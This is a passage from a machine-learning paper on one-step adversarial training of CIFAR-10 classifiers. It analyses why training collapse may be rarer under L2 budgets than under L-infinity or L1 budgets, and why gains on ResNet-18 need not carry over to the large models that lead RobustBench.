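All the scores above are for L-infinity budgets. There are two reasons to expect collapse to be less common under the usual L2 budget. First, the error of the linear approximation depends on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, this length is about 1.74 for FGSM at 8/255 and 0.5 for FGM at the usual L2 budget, so for the same curvature, the second-order error is about 12 times smaller for FGM. Second, FGM barely moves coordinates with small gradients, which are the most likely to change sign along the perturbation.

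This argument depends on the size of the budget as much as on the norm, so a large enough L2 budget would remove the advantage. It also does not rule out other kinds of instability, such as the BERT classifier's collapse under FGM training.

The random start would also work differently under L2. In high dimensions, noise drawn uniformly from the L2 ball of radius ε nearly always has a length close to ε and is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Adding a gradient step of length ε gives a perturbation about 1.41ε long, which the projection shortens to ε. This is as long as an FGM perturbation, but its component along the gradient is only about 0.71ε. The noise therefore weakens the attack without shortening the perturbation, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation does not carry over. Shortening the step instead would keep the perturbation along the gradient and reduce the curvature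 error.

One-step training with an L1 budget could fail differently, because the L1 step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient magnitude. The network would see one altered value per training image, so it might learn to resist that change and remain vulnerable to changes in other coordinates. A low curvature error would not prevent this.

### Comparison with the most robust models

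About 50 per cent under AutoAttack is a good result for ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-10, but it is well below the best L-infinity models on RobustBench. Those models have advantages besides their training method. Pan and Yao note that the leading entries differ in architecture and training time, and that many use much larger networks or hundreds of millions of generated images. By comparison, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

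Pan and Yao also warn that so much generated data may include images very similar to the test set, which would inflate the robustness scores. RobustBench shows how robust a CIFAR-10 classifier can be when developers may use more data and larger networks, while the FastAT Benchmark holds these fixed to compare training methods. The small gap between LIET and averaged PGD on ResNet-18 therefore does not show that one-step training would perform about as well as PGD at the scale of the leading models.
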